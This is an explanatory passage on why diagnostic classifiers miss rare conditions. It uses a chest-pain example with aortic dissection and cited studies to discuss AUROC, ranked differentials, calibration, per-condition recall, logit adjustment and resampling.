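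They also report an analysis of image classifiers by Rangwani and colleagues, in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Training tended to stop at a point where some small changes to the network would still have reduced the error on rare classes, but none would have reduced it on common ones. More of the same training may not help much at that point.

### A study with 805 diseases

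*Improving rare disease classification using imperfect knowledge graph* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a simpler linear model on extremely imbalanced data. The dataset contained 51,374 short descriptions that patients had posted on a Chinese website for consulting doctors. It covered 805 diseases, 571 of which each accounted for less than 0.1% of the descriptions. Both models trained on 80% of the data, and the results are averages over ten random splits.

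The study used two scores, both given here as percentages. F1 combines precision and recall, and it is zero if a model never names a disease correctly. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over patients, of 1 divided by the position of the correct disease in the model's ranking. It is 100 if the correct disease always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.

| Share of descriptions per disease | Diseases | Neural network: F1 | Neural network: MRR | Linear model: F1 | Linear model: MRR |
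|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.02% | 89 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 34.10 | 45.86 |
| 0.02–0.05% | 277 | 0.01 | 1.07 | 40.80 | 49.91 |
| 0.05–0.1% | 205 | 0.38 | 5.91 | 49.48 | 58.81 |
| 0.1–0.5% | 194 | 12.29 | 27.23 | 53.23 | 62.80 |
| 0.5–1% | 32 | 40.07 | 53.04 | 62.23 | 75.31 |

The 89 rarest diseases had at most ten descriptions each, and the neural network never named any of them correctly. It also ranked them worse than chance, with an MRR of 0.41%, compared with about 0.9% for a random ordering of all 805 diseases. The network's ranking was not much better than listing the diseases from most to least common for every patient, which would give the rarest ones about 0.13%.

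The linear model did far better on the same descriptions, so they must have contained useful evidence that the network failed to learn. The priors may explain part of the difference. The linear model used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each disease, and the scores of such classifiers are not posteriors, so a disease's rarity may have counted less against it.

The linear model's results may also overstate how well it would work for undiagnosed patients. The patients in the data already had a diagnosis when they wrote to the website, and some probably used words they had learned from their doctors. Few undiagnosed patients would use the word "syrinx", the name for the fluid-filled cavity that forms in the spinal cord in syringomyelia. But it had a weight of 1.19 for that condition, well above "numb" at 0.76.

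A model can also learn poor weights from few cases, as happened with syringomyelia, which had 12 training descriptions. The linear model gave "numb" more weight than "temperature sensation" (0.52), although losing the ability to feel heat and cold is a more specific sign. When Li, Wang and colleagues emphasised words from online encyclopedia entries about the diseases, the order reversed, with 0.82 for "temperature sensation" and 0.45 for "numb". Across the 89 rarest diseases, the added emphasis raised F1 from 34.1 to about 37.

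A classifier's performance on a rare disease depends on more than the number of cases. In a second dataset, insurance staff had written 86,663 descriptions covering 44 disease categories. The linear model's F1 was 91.6 for the five rarest categories but only 29.8 for three that were slightly more common, while the neural network scored zero on all eight. Eight categories are too few for firm conclusions, but a model seems able to learn a rare disease from very few examples when the disease has a distinctive description.

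### How to tell the two causes apart

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well the probability a classifier gives a condition separates patients who have it from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability for it than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

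AUROC largely removes the effect of the prior because it compares one patient's probability of dissection with another's. Strain can be more probable than dissection in both patients. Adding five points to every patient's dissection score would change how often dissection ranks first, but not its AUROC.

In the chest-pain example, the correct probability of dissection is 11.2% for patients with tearing pain and 0.08% for those without. Ranking patients by these two values gives an AUROC of 0.80, yet recall is zero. A high AUROC with zero recall suggests a problem with the decision rule. If the AUROC is near 0.5, the problem is more likely in the data or the learning.

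van den Goorbergh and colleagues produced the first pattern under controlled conditions. They simulated patients from a known formula with an AUROC of about 0.75, then trained logistic regression models on 2,500 or 5,000 of them. When 1% of patients had the outcome, the models' probabilities were close to correct on average. But with two possible outcomes, the top-choice rule needs a probability above 50%, and at that cut-off the median recall was 0%. The training sets contained only about 25 or 50 patients with the outcome, so a model can learn fairly sound probabilities from few cases if the relationships are simple.

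The same thing happens with real patients, even when the outcome is not especially rare. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, predicted which of 17,018 people in hospital with COVID-19 would need dialysis; 9.5% did. Their model had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a cut-off of 50% it found only 37.2% of the patients who needed dialysis. Its accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 90.5% for predicting "no dialysis" for everyone.

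A model with better separation can still have lower recall than a weaker one. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six teams' programs for detecting 30 common and rare findings on chest X-rays, each using a fixed cut-off. The winning program had an average AUROC of 0.926 and a recall of 29.6%, and another had an AUROC of 0.859 and a recall of 6.1%. The program with the worst separation, an AUROC of 0.776, had the highest recall, 52.0%, but its precision was only 16.8%.

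Other programs barely separate rare cases from the rest. In *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), which used video from a camera that patients swallow, separation was near chance for the rarest classes. *Transferability of a US claims-based machine learning model for ATTRwt-CM identification* describes a model for a rare disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle. On German insurance data, which lacked some of the information the model used, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.51. It still found 11% to 18% of the patients with the disease, but it also flagged about 17% of those without it, so recall above zero does not show that a model has learned anything useful.

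When separation is near chance, either the data or the learning may be responsible. If separation is high for the training patients but poor for new ones, the model has probably memorised its few cases. Trying another method on the same patients can show whether their data contain useful evidence. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave eight small language models the recorded findings of patients with genetic diseases. For ultra-rare diseases, no model ranked the correct disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. A program that compared the same findings with curated disease profiles did so in 25.6%, so the findings contained evidence that the small models could not use. If every method is near chance, patients may never have been asked the question that would distinguish the condition.

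AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, so it doesn't detect errors in the probabilities that leave this order unchanged. In the regularisation example, the model gave patients with tearing pain a 1.6% probability of dissection instead of 11.2%. These patients would still rank above the rest, so the AUROC would still be 0.80. Comparing the predicted probabilities with actual outcomes reveals the error. At 1.6% each, about two of the 107 patients with tearing pain should have a dissection, but 12 do. A developer should make this comparison before blaming the decision rule.

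Having so few dissections also makes the test less reliable. With only two in the held-back tenth, a useless classifier has an 8% chance of scoring above 0.8. *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* found that results for diseases with extremely few cases varied widely from one held-back group to another. If each tenth of the patients is held back in turn, all twenty dissections count toward the result, and a useless classifier would almost never reach 0.8.

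Developers also need to run the test for each condition separately, because an average across conditions can hide a failure on one of them. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.561 to 0.914 for four of the rarer chest X-ray findings. The lowest was for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung, possibly because it looks like pneumonia. Repeating the test with only pneumonia patients as the comparison group would show whether this is the reason.

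## Using the probabilities as a ranked list

If a classifier assigns a higher probability of aortic dissection to patients who have it than to those who don't, the simplest fix is to report its probabilities in order instead of only the top choice, which requires no retraining. For a patient with tearing pain, the ranked differential would be muscle strain 56.1%, coronary disease 18.7%, reflux 13.9% and aortic dissection 11.2%. A doctor seeing all four would probably want to examine the aorta. But real label sets can contain hundreds of conditions, so the developer has to cut the list off somewhere, and rare conditions tend to be near the bottom.

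### Where to cut the list

The developer can show a fixed number of conditions, often three or five. The developer can also add conditions from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 90%. A third option is a listing threshold, which includes every condition above a chosen probability, whatever its rank. The table applies these rules to the 10,000 chest-pain patients, assuming that the probabilities are correct and that the only question asked is whether the pain is tearing.

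| Rule | List with tearing pain | List without tearing pain | Coronary patients whose list includes it | Dissection patients whose list includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | Strain, coronary, reflux | Strain, reflux, coronary | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 20 |
| 85% of the probability | Strain, coronary, reflux | Strain, reflux | 20 of 1,000 | 0 of 20 |
| 90% of the probability | All four | Strain, reflux | 20 of 1,000 | 12 of 20 |
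| Threshold of 5% | All four | Strain, reflux, coronary | 1,000 of 1,000 | 12 of 20 |

For patients with tearing pain, the first three conditions add up to 88.8%, so the 85% list stops before dissection. A small increase in the setting, to 90%, adds it to the lists of 12 people with a dissection. But a list can cover 90% of patients with the common conditions alone. For patients without tearing pain, strain and reflux add up to just over 90%, so the 90% list ends before coronary disease and omits it for 980 of the 1,000 people who have it.

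A fixed-length list doesn't adjust to uncertainty. If one condition has a probability of 98%, a top-3 list adds two implausible names, and if eight conditions are about equally likely, it drops five of them. The 5% threshold handles both cases, and it can never list more than 20 conditions because the probabilities add up to 100%. It does best in this example, but only for patients whose symptoms raise the probability of dissection well above its prior. The eight dissection patients without tearing pain have a 0.08% predicted probability of dissection, and none of these rules lists it for them. A threshold low enough to include it would put dissection on all 10,000 lists, even if the threshold applied only to dissection.

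The cut does more harm when a later step cannot undo it. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a system in which language models discuss a case, starting from three candidate diagnoses. Its instructions require the final diagnosis to be one of those three. If dissection had ranked fourth at the start, it could not be the final diagnosis, whatever arguments or findings came up in the discussion.

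### What the percentages mean

A top-3 list uses only the order of the conditions, but the other rules also depend on accurate percentages. Suppose an overconfident neural network doubles every score before converting the scores to probabilities. The patient with tearing pain now gets 82.5% for strain, 9.2% for coronary disease, 5.1% for reflux and 3.3% for dissection. The top-3 list is unchanged, but dissection has fallen below the 5% threshold, and the 90% list now ends after two conditions. A developer who uses either rule should first check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

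Even well-calibrated softmax probabilities depend on which other conditions are in the label set. If the developer removes coronary disease, the probability of dissection rises from 11.2% to 13.8%. Dissection also moves up to third place and enters a top-3 list, even though the patient is the same. Splitting a condition can have the opposite effect. Suppose the developer replaces dissection with two labels for tears in different parts of the aorta, which account for 8 and 4 of the 12 patients. The labels get 7.5% and 3.7%, and the 5% threshold drops the second.

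Jones and Jones (2022), in *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy*, object to a related problem, ranking a general diagnosis such as "brain tumor" against one of its own subtypes. Their program, MidasMed, works down a tree of subtypes and reports the most specific one that the findings support. Adding up the subtypes' probabilities before cutting the list would also solve the problem with the two aortic labels.

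Softmax also assumes that each patient has exactly one condition on the list. Even if a patient certainly has both reflux and a dissection, the two probabilities cannot total more than 100%. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Differential Diagnosis* (Chishti, Jaggi and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption for its model of 15 causes of fever in India, and also assumes that the list includes every possible disease. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), which describes a system for interviewing patients, likewise assumes that one disease is chiefly responsible. The assumption keeps the calculation small, because the number of possible combinations of conditions grows from 16 for four conditions to about 10^49 for 164.

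Jones and Jones explain how assuming that one disorder causes every symptom can lead a program to give a correct diagnosis too low a probability. A blood clot in a leg vein can travel to the lungs, so a patient may have a swollen leg from the first clot and breathlessness from the second. The program then lowers the probability of each disorder because it doesn't explain the other's symptom. MidasMed instead groups causally linked disorders, calculates a probability for each combination, and adds up the probabilities of the combinations that include a given disorder. It ranked the correct diagnosis first in 93% of 30 written cases, but 30 cases are too few to show how it handles rare disorders.

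A program can also distort the percentages by treating unanswered questions as "no". *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) is about faults in networks, not patients, but it shows how this mistake lowers the probability of the true cause in the type of model used in QMR. If nobody has asked a chest-pain patient about tearing pain, the mistake would reduce the probability of dissection from 0.2% to 0.08%.

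Some classifiers avoid softmax and calculate a separate yes-or-no probability for each condition, using a function called the sigmoid:

probability of condition k = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score of k))

The formula uses only the condition's own score, so two conditions can both have a probability of 95%, and adding a label doesn't automatically lower the probabilities of the others. Rare conditions are still at a disadvantage, though. A well-calibrated yes-or-no classifier would give dissection 11.2% for a patient with tearing pain, and the usual 50% cut-off would drop it.

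### Training on whole differentials

A yes-or-no classifier can list unlikely conditions at a 50% cut-off if it is trained to predict which conditions belong in the differential rather than which disease the patient has. Sadi, Khan and Saber (2024), in *Automatic Differential Diagnosis using Transformer-Based Multi-Label Sequence Classification*, converted DDXPlus patients into short written reports and trained four neural networks to predict the diseases in each patient's reference differential. At a 50% cut-off, at least 99.7% of the predicted lists included the patient's true disease. When the lists were limited to the five highest-scoring diseases, 74% to 77% included it.

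The large drop makes sense because the networks' training labels recorded whether a disease was on the reference list, but not how high it ranked. A score of 95% therefore means that the disease almost certainly belongs on the list, not that the patient almost certainly has it. A disease that usually comes last on the list could still get a very high score, so these scores are a poor guide to which five diseases to show.

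Fansi Tchango and colleagues trained their networks on the probabilities in the differentials, which preserve the order of the diseases. They compared two versions of a system called BASD, one trained on each patient's single true disease and the other on the full differential. Before scoring, they removed every disease with a probability of 1% or less from both the predicted and the reference lists. The single-disease version recovered 21.9% of the diseases on the reference lists, and the full-differential version recovered 85.0%. Training on the full differential lowered the share of predicted diseases that were on the reference lists from 99.4% to 88.3%, a modest drop compared with the gain in diseases recovered.

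The single-disease version's probabilities may still be sound. It ranked the true disease first for 97% of the synthetic patients, compared with a little over 70% for the reference differentials. The symptoms in DDXPlus may identify the disease so clearly that a correct posterior puts almost all the probability on one disease. The version trained on differentials learned to imitate the rule-based program that wrote the lists, including the uncertainty in them.

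Those doubts can still be useful to a doctor. The doctor who reviewed the case of the 79-year-old woman with a collapsed lung wanted a thorough set of questions about her heart, even though the answers would have been "no". Training on differentials encourages a model to ask such questions. But the model can learn to list a rare condition only if the teaching program lists it, so whoever writes the reference lists still has to include rare conditions.

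### Ranking by what explains the symptoms

A patient can have a common disease unrelated to the current complaint. Richens, Lee and Johri give the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (2020). Emphysema is common among such patients, so its posterior probability may be high, but it probably did not cause these symptoms. They argue that a differential should rank diseases by how well they explain the symptoms rather than by posterior probability.

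Their model is a network of risk factors, diseases and symptoms in which a patient can have several diseases. Each disease that is present may or may not trigger a given symptom, and the symptom appears if at least one disease triggers it. One of their two scores, expected disablement, is the number of the patient's symptoms that would be expected to disappear if a doctor cured the disease:

expected disablement of D = sum, over the patient's symptoms, of the probability that curing D would remove the symptom

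The other score, expected sufficiency, is the expected number of symptoms that would remain if every cause except D disappeared. Both scores are counterfactual because they concern what would have happened under different circumstances.

The chest-pain numbers show how this can help a rare condition. Suppose now that the four conditions occur independently, so a patient can have more than one, and that each causes tearing pain at the rate in the original table.

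| Condition | Probability that a patient with tearing pain has it | Probability that curing it would remove the pain |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 82.4% | 56.0% |
| Reflux | 39.5% | 13.9% |
| Coronary disease | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| Aortic dissection | 11.3% | 11.2% |

Reflux loses most of its score because it is usually present by coincidence. Dissection loses almost nothing, since a patient who has both a dissection and tearing pain very probably has the pain because of the dissection. Dissection still ranks fourth, but reflux's score is now only slightly higher, down from three and a half times as high. If every patient had exactly one condition and nothing else could cause the pain, the counterfactual ranking would be the same as the ordinary one. Applying the method to softmax probabilities therefore would not change the ranking.

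Richens and colleagues tested the scores on 1,671 written cases. Doctors wrote the cases separately from the disease model, and the same model ranked the diseases both ways, so any difference came from the scoring. The two counterfactual scores gave almost identical results. They improved first-place accuracy by only 2.5%, but reduced the number of missed diagnoses by about 30% on lists longer than five. The results by rarity, as Richens, Lee and Johri (2021), in *Author Correction*, later completed them, were:

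| Rarity of the true disease | Cases | Average position by posterior | Average position by counterfactual score | Counterfactual ranked it higher | Posterior ranked it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 131 | 2.85 | 2.50 | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| Common | 413 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 19.4% | 1.7% |
| Uncommon | 546 | 3.72 | 3.01 | 24.7% | 1.6% |
| Rare | 353 | 4.35 | 3.72 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| Very rare | 210 | 5.45 | 4.38 | 32.9% | 1.9% |
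| Extremely rare | 18 | 4.22 | 3.56 | 27.8% | 0% |

The benefit grows as diseases become rarer, except in the last group, which has very few cases. Even so, very rare diseases have an average position below fourth, and about two-thirds of them did not move. Average positions don't show how many diseases moved into the top three or five, which is what matters if the program cuts the list there.

The study also compared the rankings with lists from 44 doctors, who named an average of 2.58 diseases per case. The program's list was always as long as the doctor's, which addressed an earlier complaint. *Paper Review* (2018), a critique of earlier tests by the same company, Babylon Health, had called it unfair to compare a program's top three diseases with a doctor's single answer. The doctors' lists included the true disease in 71.4% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the posterior ranking and 77.3%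 for the counterfactual ranking.

These results are encouraging, but they come from written cases and from Babylon's own model. The correction also disclosed that all three authors worked for Babylon. According to Lovell's *Babylon study finds new AI with ‘imagination’ is more effective than GPs*, the company's public symptom checkers had until then used the ordinary kind of ranking, so the study does not show how the new ranking would work with patients.

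*Probability of Root Cause*, a later theoretical paper by Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), shows that common measures of causal responsibility favour the nearest cause over the one that started the chain. Marfan syndrome is a rare inherited disorder that can weaken the aorta and lead to a dissection. If it causes chest pain only through the dissection, it can never score higher than the dissection on these measures. Expected disablement should have the same property in a network that links diseases to each other. This ranking suits an emergency department, where the dissection needs attention first, but is less useful for diagnosing the inherited disorder. Lu and colleagues do not dispute the results by rarity.

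### Measuring recall for each condition

The usual measure of a ranked list is top-k accuracy, the share of all patients whose true condition is among the first k listed. In the chest-pain example, the top-3 list scores 99.8% even though it never includes dissection. Top-k recall is the same measure calculated separately for each condition. It is 100% for strain, reflux and coronary disease and 0% for dissection, so the average over conditions is 75%. With the 5% threshold, the average over patients is 99.9% and the average over conditions is 90%.

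A model whose first choice is often wrong can still be a useful source of alternatives, because the right disease may be elsewhere in its top three. Chishti and colleagues tested their model on 90 written fever cases, six for each disease. The right disease was in the model's top three in 85% of cases, compared with 67% for doctors. The model's recall, which appears to count only the first diagnosis, was 53%, slightly below the doctors' 56%. For the cases with the least specific symptoms, the model's recall was only 17%, compared with 36% for doctors, but its top three included the right disease in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for doctors.

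If each rare condition has only a few cases, developers can group conditions by how common they are, as Richens and colleagues did. This gives steadier figures but may hide a condition that the program always misses. Suppose a group contains forty conditions with ten patients each, and the lists include the true condition for 95% of the patients. The twenty misses could be spread over many conditions, or they could be all the patients with two of the conditions. Developers should at least report the group average together with a list of the conditions that the program always missed.

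### Giving credit for near misses

Top-k measures treat a related disease and an absurd suggestion as equally wrong. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, propose a score that gives partial credit by using the structure of ICD-10, which groups diagnoses into categories, sections and chapters. They add the groups above each diagnosis to both the predicted and the reference list. Then they compare the expanded lists:

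hierarchical precision = share of the predicted entries that are also in the reference list

hierarchical recall = share of the reference entries that are also in the predicted list

They average each measure over patients and combine the two averages into an F1 score.

Lim and colleagues asked 22 language models for five diagnoses for each of 730 DDXPlus patients. Ranking the models by the hierarchical score instead of top-5 accuracy changed their order considerably. MediPhi, a small model trained on medical text, ranked 20th by top-5 accuracy, at 66.6%, but second by the hierarchical score. For all the models, scores fell from about 60% for chapters to between 10% and 20% for the most specific diagnoses, because the models often identified the right area of medicine but not the disease.

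One example shows why this score is a poor safeguard against omissions. A 48-year-old woman had bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways. GPT-4o listed it and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57. MediPhi's list matched more of the reference differential, including bronchitis, tuberculosis and lung cancer. Lim and colleagues consider it the more coherent list, and they may well be right.

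Dissection and coronary disease are both circulatory diseases in ICD-10. If the reference list contained only dissection and the program named only coronary disease, one of the four entries on each expanded list would match, and the program would score 25%. A doctor would be unlikely to give partial credit for this answer, because the two conditions need very different treatment. Hierarchical scores are useful for judging a whole list, but they need to be reported with per-condition recall.

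### How much ten cases can show

Per-condition recall is only as reliable as the number of cases behind it. Suppose a program lists a rare condition for all ten test patients who have it. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is (1 − m)^n. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

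With ten cases, m is 26%. A perfect result is therefore compatible with a program that misses a quarter of the patients.

| Cases, with no misses | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Published tests often have few cases, which puts them in the upper rows of the table. Sadi and colleagues wrote 100 harder cases with a doctor's help, with as few as two for some diseases. In the study by Richens and colleagues, the counterfactual score did no worse than the posterior in any of the 18 extremely rare cases, but the true rate of doing worse could still be as high as 15%.

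A large dataset does not solve this if the test sample keeps the dataset's original frequencies. Judging by Sadi and colleagues' counts, about 325 of the 1.3 million patients in DDXPlus have bronchiolitis, an infection of infants' airways. A sample of 730 in those proportions, like the one Lim and colleagues drew, would contain 0.2 bronchiolitis patients on average. Most such samples would have none, so recall for bronchiolitis would be undefined.

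At the 5% threshold, the program lists dissection for 12 of the 20 patients who have it, a recall of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. To show that the miss rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 dissections with no omissions. At one dissection per 500 people with chest pain, collecting them would take about 29,500 patients. A developer could more easily measure recall on confirmed dissections gathered from several hospitals, then use ordinary chest-pain patients to measure how often the program lists dissection for people who don't have it.

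## Correcting the scores for how common each condition is

Even on a ranked list, aortic dissection comes fourth for a patient with tearing pain, because every condition's score includes its prior, or how common it is. Developers can reduce the prior's influence by adjusting the scores after training, or by training on more examples of rare conditions or giving those examples more weight. Both approaches move rare conditions up the list, but the percentages next to them may no longer match how often patients have them.

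### Balanced error and logit adjustment

The top-choice rule already gives the best accuracy, so a rule that favours rare conditions needs a different goal. Menon and colleagues aim for the lowest balanced error:

balanced error = (sum, over conditions, of the share of that condition's patients whom the classifier misnames) ÷ (number of conditions)

When tearing pain is the only question and the top-choice rule predicts muscle strain for everyone, the error rate is 0% for strain and 100% for each of the other three conditions, so the balanced error is 75%.

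Balanced error is lowest when the classifier gives all patients with the same findings the condition in which those findings are most frequent. Predicting a condition for this group raises that condition's recall by the share of its patients who have the findings. For tearing pain, the best prediction is dissection, however rare it is, because 60% of dissection patients have tearing pain.

A classifier estimates posteriors instead of these frequencies, but Bayes' theorem connects the two. For a given set of findings, the frequency in each condition is proportional to the condition's posterior divided by its prior. The classifier's score for condition y, written f_y(x), is the logarithm of the posterior plus a constant that is the same for every condition. Dividing by the prior means subtracting its logarithm, so the rule is to choose the condition with the largest

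f_y(x) − log π_y

where x stands for the findings and π_y for the prior of y. This is logit adjustment ("logit" is another word for the score). Menon and colleagues add a setting for its strength, τ (tau):

f_y(x) − τ log π_y

A prior is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and subtracting it raises the score. At τ = 1, dissection gains 6.2 points and strain gains 0.5. For a patient with tearing pain, dissection enters the top three at a τ of about 0.04 and ranks first at about 0.28. The table shows the effect on all 10,000 patients, assuming the classifier's probabilities are correct.

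| τ | Named with tearing pain | Named without tearing pain | Accuracy | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strain | Strain | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.5 | Dissection | Strain | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| 1 | Dissection | Reflux | 29.8% | 60.1% |
| 1.25 | Dissection | Dissection | 0.2% | 75.0% |

Setting τ = 1 gives the lowest balanced error, as theory predicts, but it halves accuracy to reduce that error by a fraction of a point. The classifier then predicts reflux for everyone without tearing pain, because 99.5% of reflux patients lack this symptom, compared with 99% of strain patients. A classifier that used more symptoms would depend less on this one, but balanced error would still not account for how many patients have each condition.

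Moderate values of τ don't help the eight dissection patients without tearing pain. Dissection enters their top three only when τ reaches about 1.16, and at that value it is in the top three for all 10,000 patients.

Menon and colleagues allow other values of τ because neural networks often give inaccurate probabilities. The overconfident network described earlier, which doubles every score, also doubles the influence of the prior, so removing that influence would require τ = 2. In tests on image classifiers, adjustment with τ = 1 reduced balanced error from 38.7% to 34.0% on a set of 8,142 species. On a smaller set with ten classes, τ = 1 reduced balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6%, and the best value of τ reduced the error to 19.1%.

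### Changing what the classifier learns

An older method gives rare conditions more weight during training. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true condition a low probability. Developers can divide each patient's loss by the prior of that patient's condition, so that one dissection patient counts as much as 300 strain patients.

Menon and colleagues explain why weighting the loss often has little effect in a neural network. A large network can fit every training patient almost perfectly, which brings the loss for each one close to zero. Multiplying the loss for dissection patients by 300 then still leaves it close to zero, so the weight does little to change how the network classifies new dissection patients. Loss weights make more difference in a simpler model that can't fit every patient, because they affect which errors it makes.

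Weight normalisation divides each condition's score by the overall size of that condition's weights in the network's final layer, because common conditions tend to have larger weights. Menon and colleagues found that this pattern depends on the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. Common classes did have larger weights under stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Under Adam, weight size was unrelated to frequency or was larger for rare classes, so dividing by it did not help. Division also cannot make a negative score positive, so a rare condition with a negative score can never overtake a condition with a positive one.

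The alternative that Menon and colleagues propose is a logit-adjusted loss, which adds the prior to the scores during training only:

training probability of condition k = exp(f_k + τ log π_k) ÷ (sum of exp(f + τ log π) over all conditions)

The added term already accounts for how common each condition is, so the network's score only has to represent the evidence from the symptoms. The developer leaves the term out when classifying a new patient. On the species images, this method gave a balanced error of 33.6%, only slightly better than adjusting the scores afterwards. Developers should not use both methods together, because that would remove the prior twice. In the chest-pain example, it would put dissection first for all 10,000 patients.

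### When training frequencies are the wrong correction

Logit adjustment usually takes the priors from the training data, but the network may have learned different ones. *Prior2Posterior* (Bhat, More and colleagues, 2024) estimates the learned priors by averaging the network's probabilities over the training examples. If dissection made up 0.2% of those examples but the network gave it an average probability of 0.1%, the developer would subtract the logarithm of 0.1% from its score. The method was tested on 100 image classes, the most common with 200 times as many examples as the rarest. Accuracy rose from 43.4% without correction to 48.7% with the training frequencies and 49.6% with the learned priors, so most of the gain came from the usual correction.

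The best correction strength, τ, also varies. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) tested several values of τ in the logit-adjusted loss, and 1 was not the best on most of their image datasets. The theory behind τ = 1 assumes unlimited training data. On a dataset with 365 types of scene, average recall was highest at τ = 1.3. Raising τ from 1.1 to 1.6 increased recall for the rarest classes from 20.4% to 29.4% and reduced it for the most common ones from 35.5% to 31.2%. These figures come from the test images, so a developer who picked τ from them would overestimate the benefit.

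No value of τ can help if the network represents the few training cases differently from new cases of the same condition. In *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retrained all of CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and captions. Accuracy on rare classes fell even with the logit-adjusted loss, because the model had fitted their few training images too closely. Retraining a small part of the model, sometimes as little as 0.1% of its parameters, worked better. Adapting a large language model to symptom data with twenty cases of a disease seems likely to carry the same risk.

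A fixed correction for each condition also cannot repair errors that vary between patients. Suppose a classifier scores dissection 3 points below coronary disease for one patient and 2 points below for another, but dissection is actually more likely in the first patient and coronary disease in the second. Correcting the first patient's list requires raising dissection by more than 3 points, which wrongly puts it above coronary disease for the second patient too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Logit Adjustment* that no fixed set of corrections works in such cases.

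Their tests are also the closest evidence for large sets of medical conditions. One test used facial photographs and text from patients with 508 rare genetic disorders, and included only patients whose disorder was already among the classifier's top ten predictions. Logit adjustment increased the share of patients with the correct disorder in first place from 64.0% to 70.6%. For the less common 80% of disorders, the share rose from 62.9% to 78.8%, and it did not fall for the rest. A method that also considered the competing disorders on each patient's list reached 72.3%. Logit adjustment alone therefore provided most of the gain on this task, although it could not help patients whose disorder ranked below tenth.

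### Copying, removing and inventing patients

Resampling makes the conditions more equally common in the training data. In the chest-pain example, a developer could include each dissection patient 300 times to match the 6,000 strain patients. This has much the same effect as multiplying their loss by 300, so it has the same weakness in a large network. The developer could instead remove patients until each condition has 20, but that would discard 9,920 of the 10,000 patients and leave very little data on strain or reflux.

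SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, invents patients. It picks a patient with the rare condition and one of the five most similar patients with the same condition, then creates a new patient at a random point between them:

new patient = first patient + λ × (second patient − first patient), with λ between 0 and 1

Interpolation makes sense for blood pressure, but less so for answers to questions. If tearing pain is 1 for the first patient and −1 for the second, a λ of 0.3 gives the new patient 0.4, which is not a possible answer. A λ of 0.5 gives 0, the code for "unknown". *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, a November 2026 review by Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, reports that the original 2002 paper included a version for such data but did not evaluate it. The review also reports that tests of SMOTE rarely use data with many features. Half the dataset entries that gave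 the number of features had nine or fewer, while a symptom classifier may use hundreds.

Other programs learn to generate whole patient records. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPCLA*, point out that these generators tend to neglect rare diagnoses for the same reason that classifiers do. A developer who uses one to get additional cases of a rare condition may therefore get unrealistic ones. To address this, they apply logit adjustment early in training and gradually reduce it to zero. Compared with an earlier generator, this raised a score for plausible combinations of rare codes by 114% on one set of hospital records and 65% on another. But a generator trained on twenty dissections cannot learn about symptoms that were absent from all twenty. Simulated patients based on medical knowledge, like those in DDXPlus, can include such symptoms if someone has described them.

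Resampling can also make the test invalid. If a developer copies the dissection patients before holding back a tenth of the data for testing, the program will train on copies of the patients it is tested on. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied existing resampling methods to practical problems and found that 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it. They also cite a re-examination of more than 20 preterm birth studies, whose nearly perfect results fell sharply when the data were split first.

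### What equal numbers do to the probabilities

Training on equal numbers of all four conditions would raise the predicted probability of dissection given tearing pain from 11.2% to 94.5%. The higher figure is correct for a clinic where a quarter of the patients have a dissection, but no real clinic has such a high proportion.

If the developer knows both sets of priors, a simple formula restores the real probability:

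restored probability of k = (classifier's probability of k × real prior of k ÷ training prior of k) ÷ (the same product summed over all conditions)

| Condition | Trained on equal numbers | Real prior ÷ training prior | Product | Restored probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 1.6% | 2.4 | 3.78% | 56.1% |
| Coronary disease | 3.1% | 0.4 | 1.26% | 18.7% |
| Reflux | 0.8% | 1.192 | 0.94% | 13.9% |
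| Aortic dissection | 94.5% | 0.008 | 0.76% | 11.2% |

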